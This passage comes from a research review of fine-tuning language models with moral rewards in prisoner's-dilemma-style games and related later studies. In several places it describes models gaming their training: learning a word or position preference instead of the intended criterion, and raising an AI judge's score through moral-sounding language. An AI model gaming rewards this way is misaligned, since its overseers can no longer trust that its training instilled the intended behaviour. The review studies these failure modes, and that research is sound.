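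The partner also affects how much the model can learn from the deontological reward. Against a partner that always defects, the model sees a cooperative previous move in only 10 percent of rounds, all of them at the start of an episode. In the other 90 percent, both valid moves score 0. A model trained only with this partner might get too little practice to learn the rule, yet it could still finish with a nearly perfect moral reward. A partner that always cooperates gives the model nine times as many chances to learn about betrayal, but very few to learn how to respond when betrayed.

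A random partner is the most informative of these for a one-step learner. Half the rounds follow a cooperative move by the partner, whatever the model does, so the model keeps practicing its response to both cooperation and defection. Tit-for-tat gives less balanced practice as training goes on, because a cooperative model faces mostly cooperation and a selfish one faces mostly defection. A one-step learner also can't learn much about reciprocity from tit-for-tat, because tit-for-tat responds one round later and the training program doesn't credit that response to the move that caused it.

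### From selfish to moral training

Developers are more likely to need to correct a model that already behaves badly than to train one that has no strategy. To simulate this, Tennant and colleagues trained models on the game reward for 500 episodes, then switched to either the deontological or the utilitarian reward for another 500. They call this "unlearning", meaning that a different principle takes priority, although the model is still able to defect.

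Both moral rewards made the selfish models more cooperative, against tit-for-tat and against a second learner. Neither raised cooperation to the level reached by 1,000 episodes of purely moral training. The researchers attribute the difference to the shorter moral training, which is plausible. The fairest comparison would be with the purely moral models after 500 episodes. If those were already more cooperative, the selfish phase must have had some lasting effect.

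There is good reason to expect such an effect, because PPO learns only from answers that the model produces. If a selfish model cooperates in 1 percent of rounds, a batch of five will include a cooperative answer about once in every 20 updates. PPO therefore has few chances to reinforce cooperation, even though cooperation now earns a higher reward.

The deontological reward partly avoids this problem because it penalises what the selfish model already does. But when a model always defects against tit-for-tat, its opponent's previous move is cooperative in only one round out of five on average. At that rate, the penalty could have applied in about 500 rounds in the second half of training. That number rises as the model begins to cooperate.

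The utilitarian reward has a different difficulty. Suppose a selfish model cooperates once by chance after a run of mutual defection. The players' total payoff for that round rises from 2 to 4. Tit-for-tat responds by cooperating in the next round, and if the model goes back to defecting, the total is again 4. Training therefore rewards that defection as much as the cooperation before it. The model has to cooperate twice in a row to get a total of 6.

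This may help explain why the moral reward varied so much when the researchers switched from the game reward to the utilitarian one. It is compatible with their own suggestion that the utilitarian policy is slow to settle in any case, and that the model became unstable before it could.

The researchers also say that, in tests after training, the switched models played much like those trained only on moral rewards. Yet they report that every model except the two purely moral ones fell further short of the best possible moral reward because it had learned to cooperate less, so the switched models' play must still have differed noticeably. The results support using moral rewards to reduce a selfish habit, but they don't show that 500 episodes will remove it.

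Tennant and colleagues write in a blog post about the experiment that the method requires access to the model's weights. Developers can use it on their own models, and anyone can use it on an open model they download, but a company that rents a model through an online service usually can't.

### Failed runs and chosen settings

In one in six of the early runs, training failed because the model never produced a valid answer. Tennant and colleagues left those runs out of their analysis. A model that gives only invalid answers gets −6 every time, whichever reward the program is using, so there are no differences in reward for it to learn from and it can't improve.

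Leaving these runs out is reasonable when studying what each reward teaches, because a model that never makes a move has not been exposed to the reward. It is less reasonable when judging how reliable the method is, since anyone who follows the same procedure should expect some attempts to fail, though the failures are easy to spot. The researchers do not say whether failures were equally common under all four rewards. There is no obvious reason for the rates to differ, since the failures seem to depend on the original model's first answers.

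Showing the model a few correctly formatted answers before reinforcement learning would probably have prevented most of these failures. The examples could have used both moves equally often to avoid favouring either. Blocking every word except the two valid ones would also have worked, but the researchers had already rejected that approach.

Before the main experiment, Tennant and colleagues tried naming the moves with single letters, digits, random strings, and "action1" and "action2". They kept the pair that gave the most stable training and the most consistent behaviour between runs. They also report trying GPT2-small, a much older and smaller model.

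Researchers commonly tune reinforcement learning like this, and nothing suggests that the settings were chosen to produce a particular moral result. But agreement between the five final runs is less impressive when the settings were chosen partly because they gave consistent results. In a real application, a designer often can't try different action names to make training stable. It would help to know whether the rejected names led to different moves or just to more invalid answers.

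### The missing comparison with prompting

The simplest way to get moral behaviour from a language model is to ask for it in the prompt. If that worked as well as 1,000 episodes of training, there would be little reason to train. Tennant and colleagues therefore tested the original model with two moral prompts. One described the model as a deontological person who treats others kindly if they have acted kindly before. The other described it as a utilitarian who tries to maximise the sum of all players' payoffs.

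Neither test produced a useful result. The original model rarely replied with one of the two valid words, and the moral prompts did not change this, so the researchers could not observe any effect on its choices. The prompts were also contradictory, because each still ended with a request for the action that would achieve the highest possible score.

The experiment can't show whether training beats prompting, because a model's failure to follow the answer format isn't evidence of how well it follows a moral instruction. The experiment also doesn't show which move the original model preferred. If that model already leaned towards cooperation, the moral rewards had to change its behaviour less, and the game reward had to change it more.

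Both gaps would have been easy to fill. A language model assigns a probability to every possible answer, so the researchers could have compared the probabilities of the two valid words even when the model was unlikely to give either. They could also have allowed a longer reply and looked for the chosen action in it. They objected to restricting the output because of what a model might hide during training, but that objection is much weaker when they are only measuring a model, not training it. The format seems to have been the obstacle, because the original model gave more valid answers when the same kind of dilemma appeared as a story about cleaning a shared flat.

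The comparison matters even more for larger models, because they follow formats and moral instructions more reliably, which makes prompting a serious alternative to fine-tuning. But a user or another agent might override a moral instruction with a later one, whereas trained behavior could persist. The experiment did not test this either, although the moral models did learn to cooperate despite being asked for a high score.

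### One model and a very short answer

All the reported results come from one small model. The five random seeds vary the course of training but not the model, and another model might start with stronger habits or generalise differently from the same rewards. In the paper they presented at the International Conference on Learning Representations in April 2025, Tennant and colleagues call the method "a promising general solution" for aligning language-model agents with human values. A workshop version of the study, *Moral Intrinsic Rewards for Automated Alignment of LLM Agents*, calls the experiment "an initial implementation", which fits the evidence better.

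Using a small model makes sense, because moral training that works only on the largest systems would be of little use for the many agents that run on cheaper ones. But success with a small model doesn't guarantee success with a large one, which may be better at finding unintended ways to earn a reward. This experiment gave the model almost no opportunity to do that, because it could only choose between two words.

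The model could also have learned three of the four policies just by preferring one word, because "action1" meant cooperate throughout the main training runs. Under the utilitarian reward, a model that always answered "action1" would get the best available result without reading the payoff table or the partner's last move. The same answer would earn a perfect deontological reward, and always answering "action2" would work equally well for a one-step learner on the game reward.

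Tennant and colleagues varied the order in which the prompt mentioned the two words, so the model could not simply repeat whichever came first. They also repeated the game-reward experiment with the meanings reversed, so that "action1" meant defect. The model cooperated slightly more at first but still ended up defecting nearly 100 percent of the time. This rules out the original model's preference for "action2" as the cause of the defection. It doesn't show that the model understood the payoffs, because a model can learn to prefer either word if the meanings stay the same throughout a run.

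The blended model is the exception, because it had to choose different words depending on its partner's last move in order to avoid betrayal while defecting half the time. Its result is the best evidence in the experiment that a small language model can learn a conditional rule from a reward. But it could have learned to match the word in the prompt that described its partner's last move, without learning what the word meant. Swapping the meanings of the two words at random between episodes would have made such shortcuts fail during training and forced the model to use the payoff table.

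## Tests of what the training taught

In the main training runs, a model could earn the highest utilitarian reward by preferring the word "action1", by working out which move gives the players more points in total, or by helping its partner out of habit. Tennant and colleagues tested the trained models with other games, words and prompts, and in some of these tests the three approaches lead to different moves.

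### New payoffs

Each finished model played ten episodes of five rounds in the prisoner's dilemma and in each of four other games. With five training runs per reward, that makes 250 rounds per game. The partner moved at random, so every model had to respond to both cooperation and defection. The prompt kept its wording, including the request for the highest possible score, but "action3" now meant cooperate and "action4" meant defect. The payoffs were as follows, with the model's points first:

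| | Both cooperate | Only the model cooperates | Only the model defects | Both defect |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Prisoner's dilemma** | 3, 3 | 0, 4 | 4, 0 | 1, 1 |
| **Stag hunt** | 4, 4 | 0, 3 | 3, 0 | 1, 1 |
| **Chicken** | 2, 2 | 1, 4 | 4, 1 | 0, 0 |
| **Bach or Stravinsky** | 3, 2 | 0, 0 | 0, 0 | 2, 3 |
| **Defective coordination** | 1, 1 | 0, 0 | 0, 0 | 4, 4 |

In Bach or Stravinsky, two people want to attend a concert together but prefer different composers. "Cooperate" stands for the concert the model prefers, so the usual labels mean little in this game. In the game called defective coordination, both players do best if they both choose the move labeled "defect", which gives them a combined score of 8, compared with 2 for mutual cooperation.

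#### Moral regret

Tennant and colleagues scored the models by moral regret, which is the best moral reward attainable in a game minus the moral reward the model received. The best deontological reward is always 0, so deontological regret equals the penalty the model incurs. Against a random partner, the average deontological regret per round would be 1.5 for constant defection, 0.75 for random choice, and 0 for constant cooperation.

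Utilitarian regret is harder to interpret. The largest combined score differs between games, so the researchers normalised the results. The largest score also depends on the partner's move, which means that even a perfect utilitarian has some regret when the partner moves at random. The next table shows how much, calculated from the payoffs as a share of the largest combined score in each game:

| | Average total if the model cooperates | Average total if it defects | Regret from always cooperating | Lowest possible regret |
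|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Prisoner's dilemma** | 5 | 3 | 17% | 17% |
| **Stag hunt** | 5.5 | 2.5 | 31% | 31% |
| **Chicken** | 4.5 | 2.5 | 10% | 10% |
| **Bach or Stravinsky** | 2.5 | 2.5 | 50% | 50% |
| **Defective coordination** | 1 | 4 | 88% | 50% |

The experiment produced a similar pattern. The utilitarian model did better in Chicken than in the prisoner's dilemma and worse in the other three games, especially defective coordination. Its higher regret in the stag hunt and in Bach or Stravinsky is not evidence that the training failed to carry over, because no policy could have done better against this partner. Constant cooperation is the best policy, or tied for best, in all five games except defective coordination, so only that game can show whether the model was maximising the combined score.

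#### The utilitarian model

The utilitarian model cooperated almost every time, whatever the payoffs and whatever its partner had just done. In the defective coordination game, cooperating instead of defecting lowered the average total from 4 points a round to 1, and the model's own average score from 2 points to half a point. The prompt asked for a high score, so both the instruction and the moral criterion favoured defecting.

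The result is also evidence against the model having learned a habit of helping its partner, because the partner would have gained just as much from the model's defection. Like the move that used to help the partner, "action3" has the lower number in its name and comes first in the table, but it has nothing else in common with that move. A model that recognised cooperation by its effects would have chosen "action4".

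Tennant and colleagues offer two explanations. The first is that mutual cooperation was the best outcome in the training game, so the model learned a bias towards cooperating unrelated to its moral goal. This fits the result well. The second is that the model may be unable to take its partner's previous move into account. This explains less, because a random partner's last move doesn't predict its next one, and defecting gives the higher average total whatever the last move was.

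In their introduction, the researchers present explicit moral rewards as a response to goal misgeneralisation, in which a model learns a goal that fits its training but differs from the one its designers intended. The utilitarian model is a clear example. Its reward was explicit, but the reward formula always favoured the same answer in the training game, and the model learned to give that answer rather than to apply the formula.

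#### The deontological model

The deontological model had very little moral regret in any of the five games. It almost never defected after its partner cooperated, and it mostly defected after its partner defected.

A single policy could produce both the second finding and the apparently conflicting training results, in which this model came to prefer cooperation in general. Suppose that a model always cooperates after cooperation and defects after two out of three defections. Against tit-for-tat, it would still cooperate in about 75 percent of rounds over the five-round training episodes, because the partner answers each cooperative move with another. Against a random partner, it would face a defection half the time, so its retaliation would be easier to see.

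In their conference slides, Tennant, Hailes and Musolesi (2025) conclude that norm-based policies generalise better than consequentialist ones to other games. Tennant and colleagues make the same claim in their blog post but limit it to "our implementation".

The comparison is not quite fair, because changing the payoffs affected the two criteria differently. The deontological rule doesn't depend on points, so it required the same conduct under the new payoffs, and a model that ignored the payoff table would have passed. To pass in defective coordination, the utilitarian model had to read the new numbers and reverse its usual choice.

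The utilitarian model also did about as well as the deontological model on the deontological measure. An agent that always cooperates can't betray anyone, so it gets a perfect score on this measure even if it was never taught the rule against betrayal. Low deontological regret is weak evidence that a model has learned the rule. Better evidence is that the deontological model changed its move according to what its partner had done. A habit of cooperating or a fixed preference for one word would not produce that behavior.

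The blended model had more regret than the two purely moral models, although it had apparently learned tit-for-tat and so should have done well on this measure too. Tennant and colleagues attribute this to less cooperative policies, but defecting after a defection carries no penalty. The blended model must have responded to cooperation with defection more often than the purely moral models did, so either it had learned tit-for-tat incompletely or it lost part of the rule outside training.

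### New words and a reordered table

Tennant and colleagues introduced "action3" and "action4" to check that the models were not just repeating a memorised word. The results followed the same pattern as with the original words, so the models had not learned only to produce the exact text "action1". But the new words closely resemble the old ones, and in all the tests that used them, the lower number meant cooperate, as it had in training. A model that had learned to pick the lower number would have behaved the same way with both pairs.

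#### Swapping the trained words

A harder test swapped the meanings of the original words, so that "action2" meant cooperate and "action1" meant defect. The models trained to be more cooperative now appeared worse, and the model trained on the game reward appeared very moral. It had learned to answer "action2" when that meant defecting, and it kept giving that answer when it helped its partner.

The table showed that "action1" would earn the selfish model more points, and its instructions were to earn points, but it kept choosing the other word. So it had not learned to pursue its own interest, at least not in a way that could override its tendency to choose that word. The researchers conclude that the models had learned the meanings of the two training words and could not reason about them in reverse. But if a model keeps choosing a word after the word's meaning has changed, a simpler description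 is that it learned to choose the word itself.

The printed prompt for this test also separates a move's name from its position in the table. The cooperative move stayed in the top row and the left-hand column, and only its name changed. After selfish training, a model that had learned to choose the bottom row would have kept defecting, but the selfish model chose by name instead.

The swap also tests whether the deontological model kept its rule in the other games just by copying its partner's last word. The swap would not have affected a pure copier, because answering "action2" with "action2" would still mean answering cooperation with cooperation. If the deontological model was among those that got worse, as the researchers' description implies, it was doing more than copying. It may have tended to match its partner but also preferred the word that avoided penalties in training.

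#### Reversing the table

The researchers also reversed the order of the rows, the columns, or both in the payoff table, while keeping "action3" as the cooperative move. These changes don't alter the game, so a model that used the payoffs would play the same way in every version.

Most models played much the same way when only the rows or only the columns changed. When both changed, the selfish model chose the cooperative word as often as it had previously chosen the word for defecting, and it appeared more cooperative than the utilitarian and deontological models. Tennant and colleagues suggest that the models had attached meaning to the relative order of the two words in the table. They note that the cooperative word was now at the bottom left, where the word for defecting had been.

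That location can't fully explain the results, because reversing only the rows also puts the cooperative word at the bottom left, and this made little difference. A combination of cues would fit better. In the original layout, the word for defecting has the higher number, the lower row and the right-hand column. Reversing either the rows or the columns removes one of these cues. Reversing both leaves only the number, and the selfish model switched in that case. With the trained words, the word itself seems to have outweighed both positions. This is a guess from a handful of results, but it shows how a model could play consistently across several layouts without using the payoffs.

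### Prose, stories and prompts without a game

The other tests moved further from the training prompt. All of them used "action3" and "action4".

In the mildest version, four sentences replaced the payoff table, each giving the points for one combination of moves, and the partner was described as "a friend". The models chose very similarly to how they had with the table. This is some of the better evidence for the researchers' view that the policies carry over, because the models could not rely on the table's layout, although they could still use the point values in the sentences.

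The story about a shared flat contained no points. "Action3" meant cleaning the flat and "action4" meant waiting for the flatmate to clean it. The prompt described the four outcomes in ordinary language, such as enjoying a clean flat after doing nothing, and the model had to say what it would do this time, with no request for a high score. The models' choices moved closer to chance, although this story should have been a good place for a moral value to appear if training had taught one. The selfish model still leaned towards defecting, and the utilitarian and deontological models towards cooperating.

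A simple preference for the lower number doesn't explain this weakening either, since the words were the same as in the other tests. What the models learned seems to have depended partly on the prompt resembling the one used in training. The remaining lean could reflect a weak concern for the flatmate or a weakened preference for a word.

The next version named the prisoner's dilemma and asked the model to assume its traditional payoffs. Choices were again closer to random, with the same leanings. The prompt never said which word meant cooperate, so even a cooperative model that understood the problem would be expected to choose at random. When the moral models favoured "action3", they were either treating the lower number as cooperation or simply choosing the lower number.

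#### Asking for a move in no particular game

Three further prompts included no payoffs and did not name any game. The first was only a request to choose between the two words. The second added that the model was playing a game with another agent, and the third also included the other agent's last move.

For the first prompt, the utilitarian and deontological models mostly gave answers other than the two words, while the blended model usually chose one of them. When the prompt mentioned a game, most models gave one of the two words more than 80 percent of the time, and slightly more often when the prompt included a previous move. The deontological model strongly favoured the lower-numbered word.

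Tennant and colleagues suggest that the values taught in training may "spill over" to any situation described as a game. Alternatively, they suggest, the model may have learned to choose the first of two numbered words in response to any similar prompt. The second explanation needs fewer assumptions, because nothing in these prompts makes choosing either word kind or selfish.

The researchers used the prompt with a previous move to test for reciprocity, which they defined as repeating the other agent's last move. The utilitarian and deontological models matched "action3" more often than chance, and the selfish and blended models did the same with "action4". Tennant and colleagues see a similarity to the moral models' behaviour in the prisoner's dilemma. They also take the selfish model's tendency to answer "action3" with "action4" as a sign that selfish motivation can spread to other settings.

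A fixed preference for one action would give the same results. A model that always answers "action3" matches every "action3" and never matches "action4", so it appears to reciprocate cooperation and forgive defection. A model that always answers "action4" appears to exploit cooperators. A model would show reciprocity by choosing "action3" more often after "action3" than after "action4". The blended model, whose training most encouraged such a rule, is listed only among those that matched "action4".

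### What training on several games would separate

The results with new words and with payoffs in prose are consistent with the researchers' reading that values carried over, but they are no better evidence for it than for a learned preference for the lower number. The results from the defective coordination game, the swapped words and the reversed table are better evidence for a preference for a particular word or position than for values. Such a preference alone doesn't explain how the deontological model responds to its partner's last move. That response requires some conditional behaviour, though not necessarily an understanding of betrayal.

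These results leave open whether the method can teach a criterion, because the training never required one. In their slides, Tennant and colleagues propose fine-tuning on more diverse prompts and games to improve generalisation and robustness.

For the utilitarian reward, the best move would have to differ between training games. Suppose half the training rounds used the prisoner's dilemma and half used defective coordination, with a random partner. Constant cooperation would earn an average utilitarian reward of 3, constant defection would earn 3.5, and choosing the better move in each game would earn 4.5. A model that always preferred the same move would lose reward, which it did not in the original training. A model could still memorise the two payoff tables, so it would be better to draw new payoffs for each episode and test the model on tables it had never seen.

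For the deontological reward, which doesn't depend on points, swapping the meanings of the words between episodes would help more than adding games with different payoffs. To rule out copying, the designer could give the two players different words for their moves. The designer would also need to define cooperation by its effects, for example as the move that gives the partner more points on average. By that definition, "action4" is the cooperative move in defective coordination, so the rule would forbid different behaviour in that game from what Tennant and colleagues penalised.

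A model this small might fail such tests because it can't do the arithmetic. Asking it directly which move gives the larger combined score would help show whether it can't identify that move or can but doesn't tend to choose it.

Variety alone may not be enough. *Pedagogical Games*, a later study of moral fine-tuning on numerical games, found that training reduced harmful actions in unrelated environments only when the models had played repeated public goods games, in which group members decide whether to contribute to a shared pool. Training on two-player reciprocity games did not reduce them.

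## Later training studies with other models and rewards

Before training, the small model in the main experiment gave valid answers so rarely that Tennant and colleagues couldn't tell which move it tended to choose. Later researchers mostly used larger models, and several measured how those models behaved before training. This initial behavior limits what a model can learn from a moral reward, because training changes the model only when some of its answers earn higher rewards than others.

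### How models behave before moral training

*When Ethics and Payoffs Diverge* (Backmann, Guzman Piedrahita and colleagues, 2025) tested nine language models without training them further. The models played the repeated prisoner's dilemma and a public goods game, each in a neutral form and as business stories in which cooperating was the ethical choice. In one story, two companies that build language models decide each month whether to train on data that violates users' privacy. If only one does, it wins 75 percent of the new customers. The partner was a program that either always cooperated or always defected.

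All nine models cooperated more in the ethical stories than in the neutral games, but their cooperation rates in the stories ranged from 7.9 percent for Qwen-3-235B to 76.3 percent for GPT-4o-mini. No model was consistently moral. The models all date from the first half of 2025 or earlier, so the rates are weak evidence about newer models.

The privacy story also shows a weakness of the utilitarian reward. Each customer is worth one unit of profit. When only one company violates privacy, the two still share the whole market, so their combined profit is the same as when neither does. The payoffs don't include the harm to users. Training on combined profit would therefore reward a model equally for respecting or violating privacy when its rival respects it.

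A model's starting behaviour also depends heavily on the test. GPT-4o cooperated 20 percent of the time in Backmann and colleagues' neutral games. In *Aligning Large Language Model Agents with Rational and Moral Preferences*, Lu, Dhanda and colleagues (2026) tested the same model in a one-round prisoner's dilemma where one player moves before the other, and it cooperated 97 percent of the time when it moved first. Half of the partners in Backmann and colleagues' games always defected, which explains part of the gap, but a model that copied its partner would still have cooperated in about half of the rounds. A designer who wants to know how much a moral reward has to change a model's behaviour should first measure that behaviour in the training game itself.

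### A penalty that almost never applies

In *Does Moral Reasoning Training Help or Hurt?*, Singh (2026) trained larger models, Gemma-2 (9 and 27 billion parameters) and Llama-3.1 (8 billion), on the iterated prisoner's dilemma. As in the main experiment, Singh used PPO and a tit-for-tat partner. The study compared three rewards, of which one was the game reward alone, one added a moral reward for the model's action, and one added a score for the model's moral reasoning.

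The 27B model cooperated in more than 95 percent of rounds before any training, so the action-based reward had little to correct. In one training run, it applied to 10 of 3,040 samples of play (0.3 percent). PPO updated the model on 32 samples at a time, so at least 85 of the 95 updates contained no moral signal.

After training with either moral reward, the 27B model was nevertheless much less likely to abandon ethical choices when instructed to adopt an unethical persona, although it still sometimes did. Singh suggests that rewards may steer training even when they are too rare to affect the training curves.

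To check whether the moral content mattered, Singh trained two more models with random numbers between 0 and 4 as the reward. Neither resisted the pressure measurably better than the untrained model. Random numbers are a good control for the reasoning score, which has the same range and also comes with every answer, but a weaker one for the action-based reward, which is nearly always absent. Some other property of a rare reward could explain the action-based result, and Singh acknowledges that a rare reward with no moral content would have been the right comparison. Training on the game reward alone also brought no clear improvement, so the points from the game are an unlikely explanation.

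Singh also tested the models on 200 questions from ETHICS, a benchmark that asks whether an action is wrong or an excuse is reasonable. The 27B model's accuracy fell from 78.0 percent to 66.5 percent after training with either moral reward, but only to 77.5 percent after training on the game reward. It still answered in the correct format, so the drop came from changed judgments. The smaller models showed no such drop, and the 9B model scored slightly higher, which suggests that the decline is avoidable. The game results alone would not have revealed the problem, because the 27B model cooperated about as often as before.

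When a penalty rarely applies, the obvious remedy is to train the model in situations where it often behaves badly. *Moral Intrinsic Rewards for Automated Alignment of LLM Agents* calls for more diverse environments, and these would need to include such situations if the model already cooperates in a bare payoff table. The business stories would suit many of the models that Backmann and colleagues tested.

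### Rewarding moral reasoning

Another remedy is to reward something that varies even when the action doesn't. In Singh's third condition, the model wrote an explanation of its choice. Another language model, Claude Sonnet 4.6, scored the explanation on the quality of its reasoning, its consistency with deontological ethics and whether it supported the chosen action, with a penalty for "gamification".

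This works only if the judge gives different answers different scores. Singh reports an average score of 0.56 for a model with 2 billion parameters, with a standard deviation of only 0.01. PPO would have had almost nothing to learn from, since nearly every answer scored about as expected. The standard deviation was 0.04 for the 9B model and 0.05 for the 27B model. At 27B, the reasoning score and the action-based reward had similar effects in the main comparison.

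Singh concludes that at the smallest size the score rewarded moral language rather than moral conduct. A near-constant score means the judge was failing to separate good conduct from bad, but it is weaker evidence that the model learned to talk morally, because a constant reward gives a model little to learn from. The origin of the 2B figure is also unclear, because Singh describes training only the three larger models, and Tennant and colleagues' experiment with a 2B model didn't use a judge.

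Scores that vary more can still reward the wrong thing. Singh lists several ways for a model to raise its score without acting better:

- It can write longer or more cautious explanations, or mention ethical theories by name, if the judge happens to favour these.
- It can move towards the judge's own moral opinions, which may differ from people's.
- It can learn to reason well faster than it learns to act well.

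Checking that the reasoning supports the action catches only the most obvious cases, because a fluent model can write a coherent defence of a betrayal. Singh did not compare the judge's scores with human moral judgments, so he could not have detected a drift away from those judgments. The 27B model may also have benefited just from learning to imitate a stronger model's style of reasoning. Singh could have tested this by using a judge that scored some non-moral quality of the explanations.

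A judge also gives up the transparency of a written formula, because nobody can work out a language model's opinion by hand.

### Training on written dilemmas

In the games so far, a program can calculate the moral reward from the payoffs. An and Du (2026), in *MoralReason*, instead trained a model on written dilemmas. In one, the model must decide whether to kill a wounded enemy soldier who will soon be able to fight again. These dilemmas have no payoffs, so An and Du used Claude Sonnet 4 to determine which option each moral theory favours. It reasoned through 680 dilemmas from the standpoint of utilitarianism, deontology and virtue ethics in turn. In the soldier's case, it chose killing him under utilitarianism and sparing him under the other two.

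An and Du kept the 171 dilemmas on which the theories disagreed, and used 119 for training and 50 for testing. They trained a separate copy of Qwen3-4B, a model with 4 billion parameters, for each theory. The model gained 3 points for choosing the labelled option, lost 1 for choosing the other and lost 3 for giving no clear decision. It also gained 0.3 points for each keyword associated with the theory, up to a maximum of 2.

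The cap prevents keywords from making up for a wrong choice. The labelled option earns at least 3 points without any keywords, while the other earns at most 1 with all of them. But keywords can still dominate what the model learns from a given dilemma. An and Du used group relative policy optimization (GRPO), an algorithm that compares several answers to the same prompt and reinforces those that score above the group's average. If all four answers in a group choose the same option, their scores differ only because of keywords, and the model learns nothing about which option to choose. A model that picks the labelled option 90 percent of the time will produce such a group in about two thirds of cases.

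The tests used new dilemmas and did not mention any theory. An and Du measured each copy's alignment with the three theories on a scale where the three scores add up to 1:

| Training target | Score for that theory before training | Best score during training |
|---|---|---|
| Utilitarianism | 0.207 | 0.964 |
| Deontology | 0.207 | 0.657 |
| Virtue ethics | 0.586 | 0.586 (no gain) |

The utilitarian score was still rising at the end of training, while the deontological score peaked halfway through and then declined. The original model already leaned towards virtue ethics, and more training in that direction lowered the score. The utilitarian and deontological results are the reverse of those in the main experiment, where Tennant and colleagues concluded that the deontological rule carried over to new games better than the utilitarian one. The ranking seems to depend on how researchers turn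 each theory into a reward and a test, so neither study supports a general claim about which theory is easier to teach.

The formula for these scores exaggerates differences between theories, so they can't be read as percentages of correct choices. With one possible setting, for example, a model that made the utilitarian choice in 90 percent of dilemmas and matched each of the other theories in 30 percent would score about 0.91 for utilitarianism. An and Du also report the best score reached during training, measured on the same 50 dilemmas they use for the final result, which favours scores that were high by chance.

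The order of the options is another possible weakness. In the researchers' evaluation data, the first option matches the deontological label about 75 percent of the time, often because it is a refusal to do something drastic. A model that learned to prefer the first option, or to refuse, could therefore look deontological. The first option matches the utilitarian label only about 59 percent of the time, so the larger utilitarian gain is harder to explain this way. Swapping the options would have shown whether their order affected the results.

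### Homo moralis, a third criterion

Lu and colleagues trained GPT-4o on a criterion that neither adds up the players' points nor penalises a particular act. It comes from economics, where "homo moralis" is a person who partly asks what would happen if everyone acted as they do. The idea resembles Kant's test of whether one could want one's own rule to become universal. The agent's utility is

(1 − κ) × own expected payoff + κ × own payoff if the partner acted the same way.

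The weight κ is 0 for a purely self-interested agent and 1 for an agent that considers only the universal case. Lu and colleagues set it to 0.5.

In the main experiment's game, cooperating earns the agent 1 point less than defecting, whatever its partner does. If both players make the same move, cooperating earns the agent 3 points and defecting earns 1. With weight κ on the second comparison and 1 − κ on the first, the advantage of cooperating is 2κ − (1 − κ), or 3κ − 1, so the agent should cooperate when κ is above 1/3. The weight on the partner's points has the same threshold, but this formula doesn't include the partner's points.

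The two criteria lead to different choices in other games. In Chicken, a utilitarian agent defects against a partner who cooperates, because that raises the combined payoff. Homo moralis with κ at 0.5 prefers to cooperate unless it is certain that the partner will cooperate, in which case it is indifferent between the two moves, because players would earn nothing if everyone defected.

#### Training by example

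Lu and colleagues trained GPT-4o on worked answers instead of using a reward. For each type of agent, they calculated the best choices in a one-round prisoner's dilemma with varying payoffs, wrote out the reasoning, and trained the model to reproduce 400 of these answers. This avoids the problem of a penalty that rarely applies, because each example contains the right answer whether or not the model would have found it. The method also works through OpenAI's fine-tuning service, without access to the model's weights. However, the designer must be able to calculate the right answer, which is rarely possible outside a simple game.

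In this version of the game the second player sees the first player's move, so a strategy consists of three choices. The table shows how often each model cooperated, averaged over six sets of payoffs:

| | GPT-4o before training | Self-interested training | Homo moralis training |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Moving first** | 97% | 100% | 98% |
| **After the partner cooperates** | 98% | 0% | 89% |
| **After the partner defects** | 2% | 0% | 6% |

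The homo moralis model behaves like a conditional cooperator because of its utility function. If everyone opens with cooperation, nobody ever has to respond to a defection. The universal part of the utility therefore does not depend on how the agent would respond to one, and self-interest favours defecting. Unlike the utilitarian reward, this utility function can protect an agent from a partner who moves first and defects.

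But GPT-4o already behaved this way, so the averages are poor evidence that the training worked. One set of payoffs provides better evidence. Mutual cooperation earned each player 45 points, while exploiting a cooperator earned 90 and left the partner with 10. If everyone cooperated as first player and defected as second, each would average 50 points, so defecting as second player scores higher even on the universal part of the utility. The homo moralis model cooperated after cooperation in only 32 percent of these games, compared with 90 percent for the original GPT-4o. It had learned to respond to the payoffs, even though this made the "moral" agent less cooperative.

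The model had learned the criterion only approximately. When mutual cooperation earned 55 points instead of 45, it always cooperated after its partner did, although its utility still favoured defecting. Given its stated belief that 90 percent of partners would open by cooperating, exploiting them would have raised its expected payoff by about 16 points and lowered the universal payoff by 5. The self-interested model also deviated from its utility by always cooperating when it moved first, although its beliefs about its partner made defecting more profitable. Lu and colleagues suggest that their training examples contained too many cases where opening with cooperation was the best choice.

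Lu and colleagues fitted a utility function to the models' choices. Their estimate of κ rose from 0.05 before training to 0.41 after homo moralis training, close to the intended 0.5. It also rose to 0.17 after self-interested training, although the intended value was 0.

#### Cars and prices

The researchers then tested the models on problems unlike the training game, including questions about self-driving cars that sacrifice their passengers to save more people. When the passengers were family members, the self-interested model became less willing to buy such a car, while the homo moralis model's preferences stayed the same. Both results fit the researchers' criteria.

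The utility function did not predict how the homo moralis model would behave in the second test, a new setting in which two sellers repeatedly set prices. If both sellers acted alike, each would earn the most by charging a high price, so homo moralis should be more inclined to collude than a self-interested seller. Instead, the model charged less than the others. Under instructions that emphasised competition, its price was well below the level at which neither seller could gain by changing only its own price. Lu and colleagues present this as a sign that moral preferences may make markets more competitive. But the model may have picked up a general idea of moral behaviour, which includes treating customers fairly, and applied that instead of the formula.

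### Summed payoffs and reciprocity without a moral reward

Piche, Muqeeth and colleagues (2025) provide the most direct later comparison between self-interest and the utilitarian reward in *Learning Robust Social Strategies with Large Language Models*. They first trained models from the Llama, Gemma and Qwen families against copies of themselves, rewarding each agent for its own points. In the iterated prisoner's dilemma, every model cooperated at least some of the time at first but ended up defecting.

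The main experiment left open whether a selfish model would learn to cooperate if it were also credited for later rounds. Its selfish model received credit only for the current round, and a longer view would have favoured cooperating with tit-for-tat. Piche and colleagues also credited each move with the points from the later rounds of a ten-round game, but their models still learned to defect. This is probably because each model played against a copy that was still learning, which may not repay cooperation as reliably as tit-for-tat does. Looking ahead therefore isn't enough to keep two selfish learners cooperating.

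#### Dividing coins

The comparison with summed payoffs uses a game in which two players divide ten coins each round. Each coin is worth 10 points to the player with the winning rock-paper-scissors hand and 1 point to the other. Each player sees only their own hand. The players send one message each, then both state how many coins they want. If the requests total more than ten, they receive coins in proportion to their requests.

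The best joint plan is to be honest and give every coin to the player who values it more, which earns each player an average of 50 points a round. If both always ask for everything, they get five coins each and average 27.5 points.

Piche and colleagues trained agents based on Qwen-2.5-7B on their own points, on the sum of both players' points, and with a third method called Advantage Alignment. These are their average points per round:

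| Agent | Partner | Agent's points | Partner's points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Own points | Own points | 27.5 | 27.5 |
| Summed points | Summed points | 49.9 | 49.9 |
| Summed points | Own points | 17.5 | 50.6 |
| Advantage Alignment | Advantage Alignment | 41.6 | 41.6 |
| Advantage Alignment | Own points | 26.2 | 30.0 |
| Advantage Alignment | Summed points | 44.9 | 37.1 |

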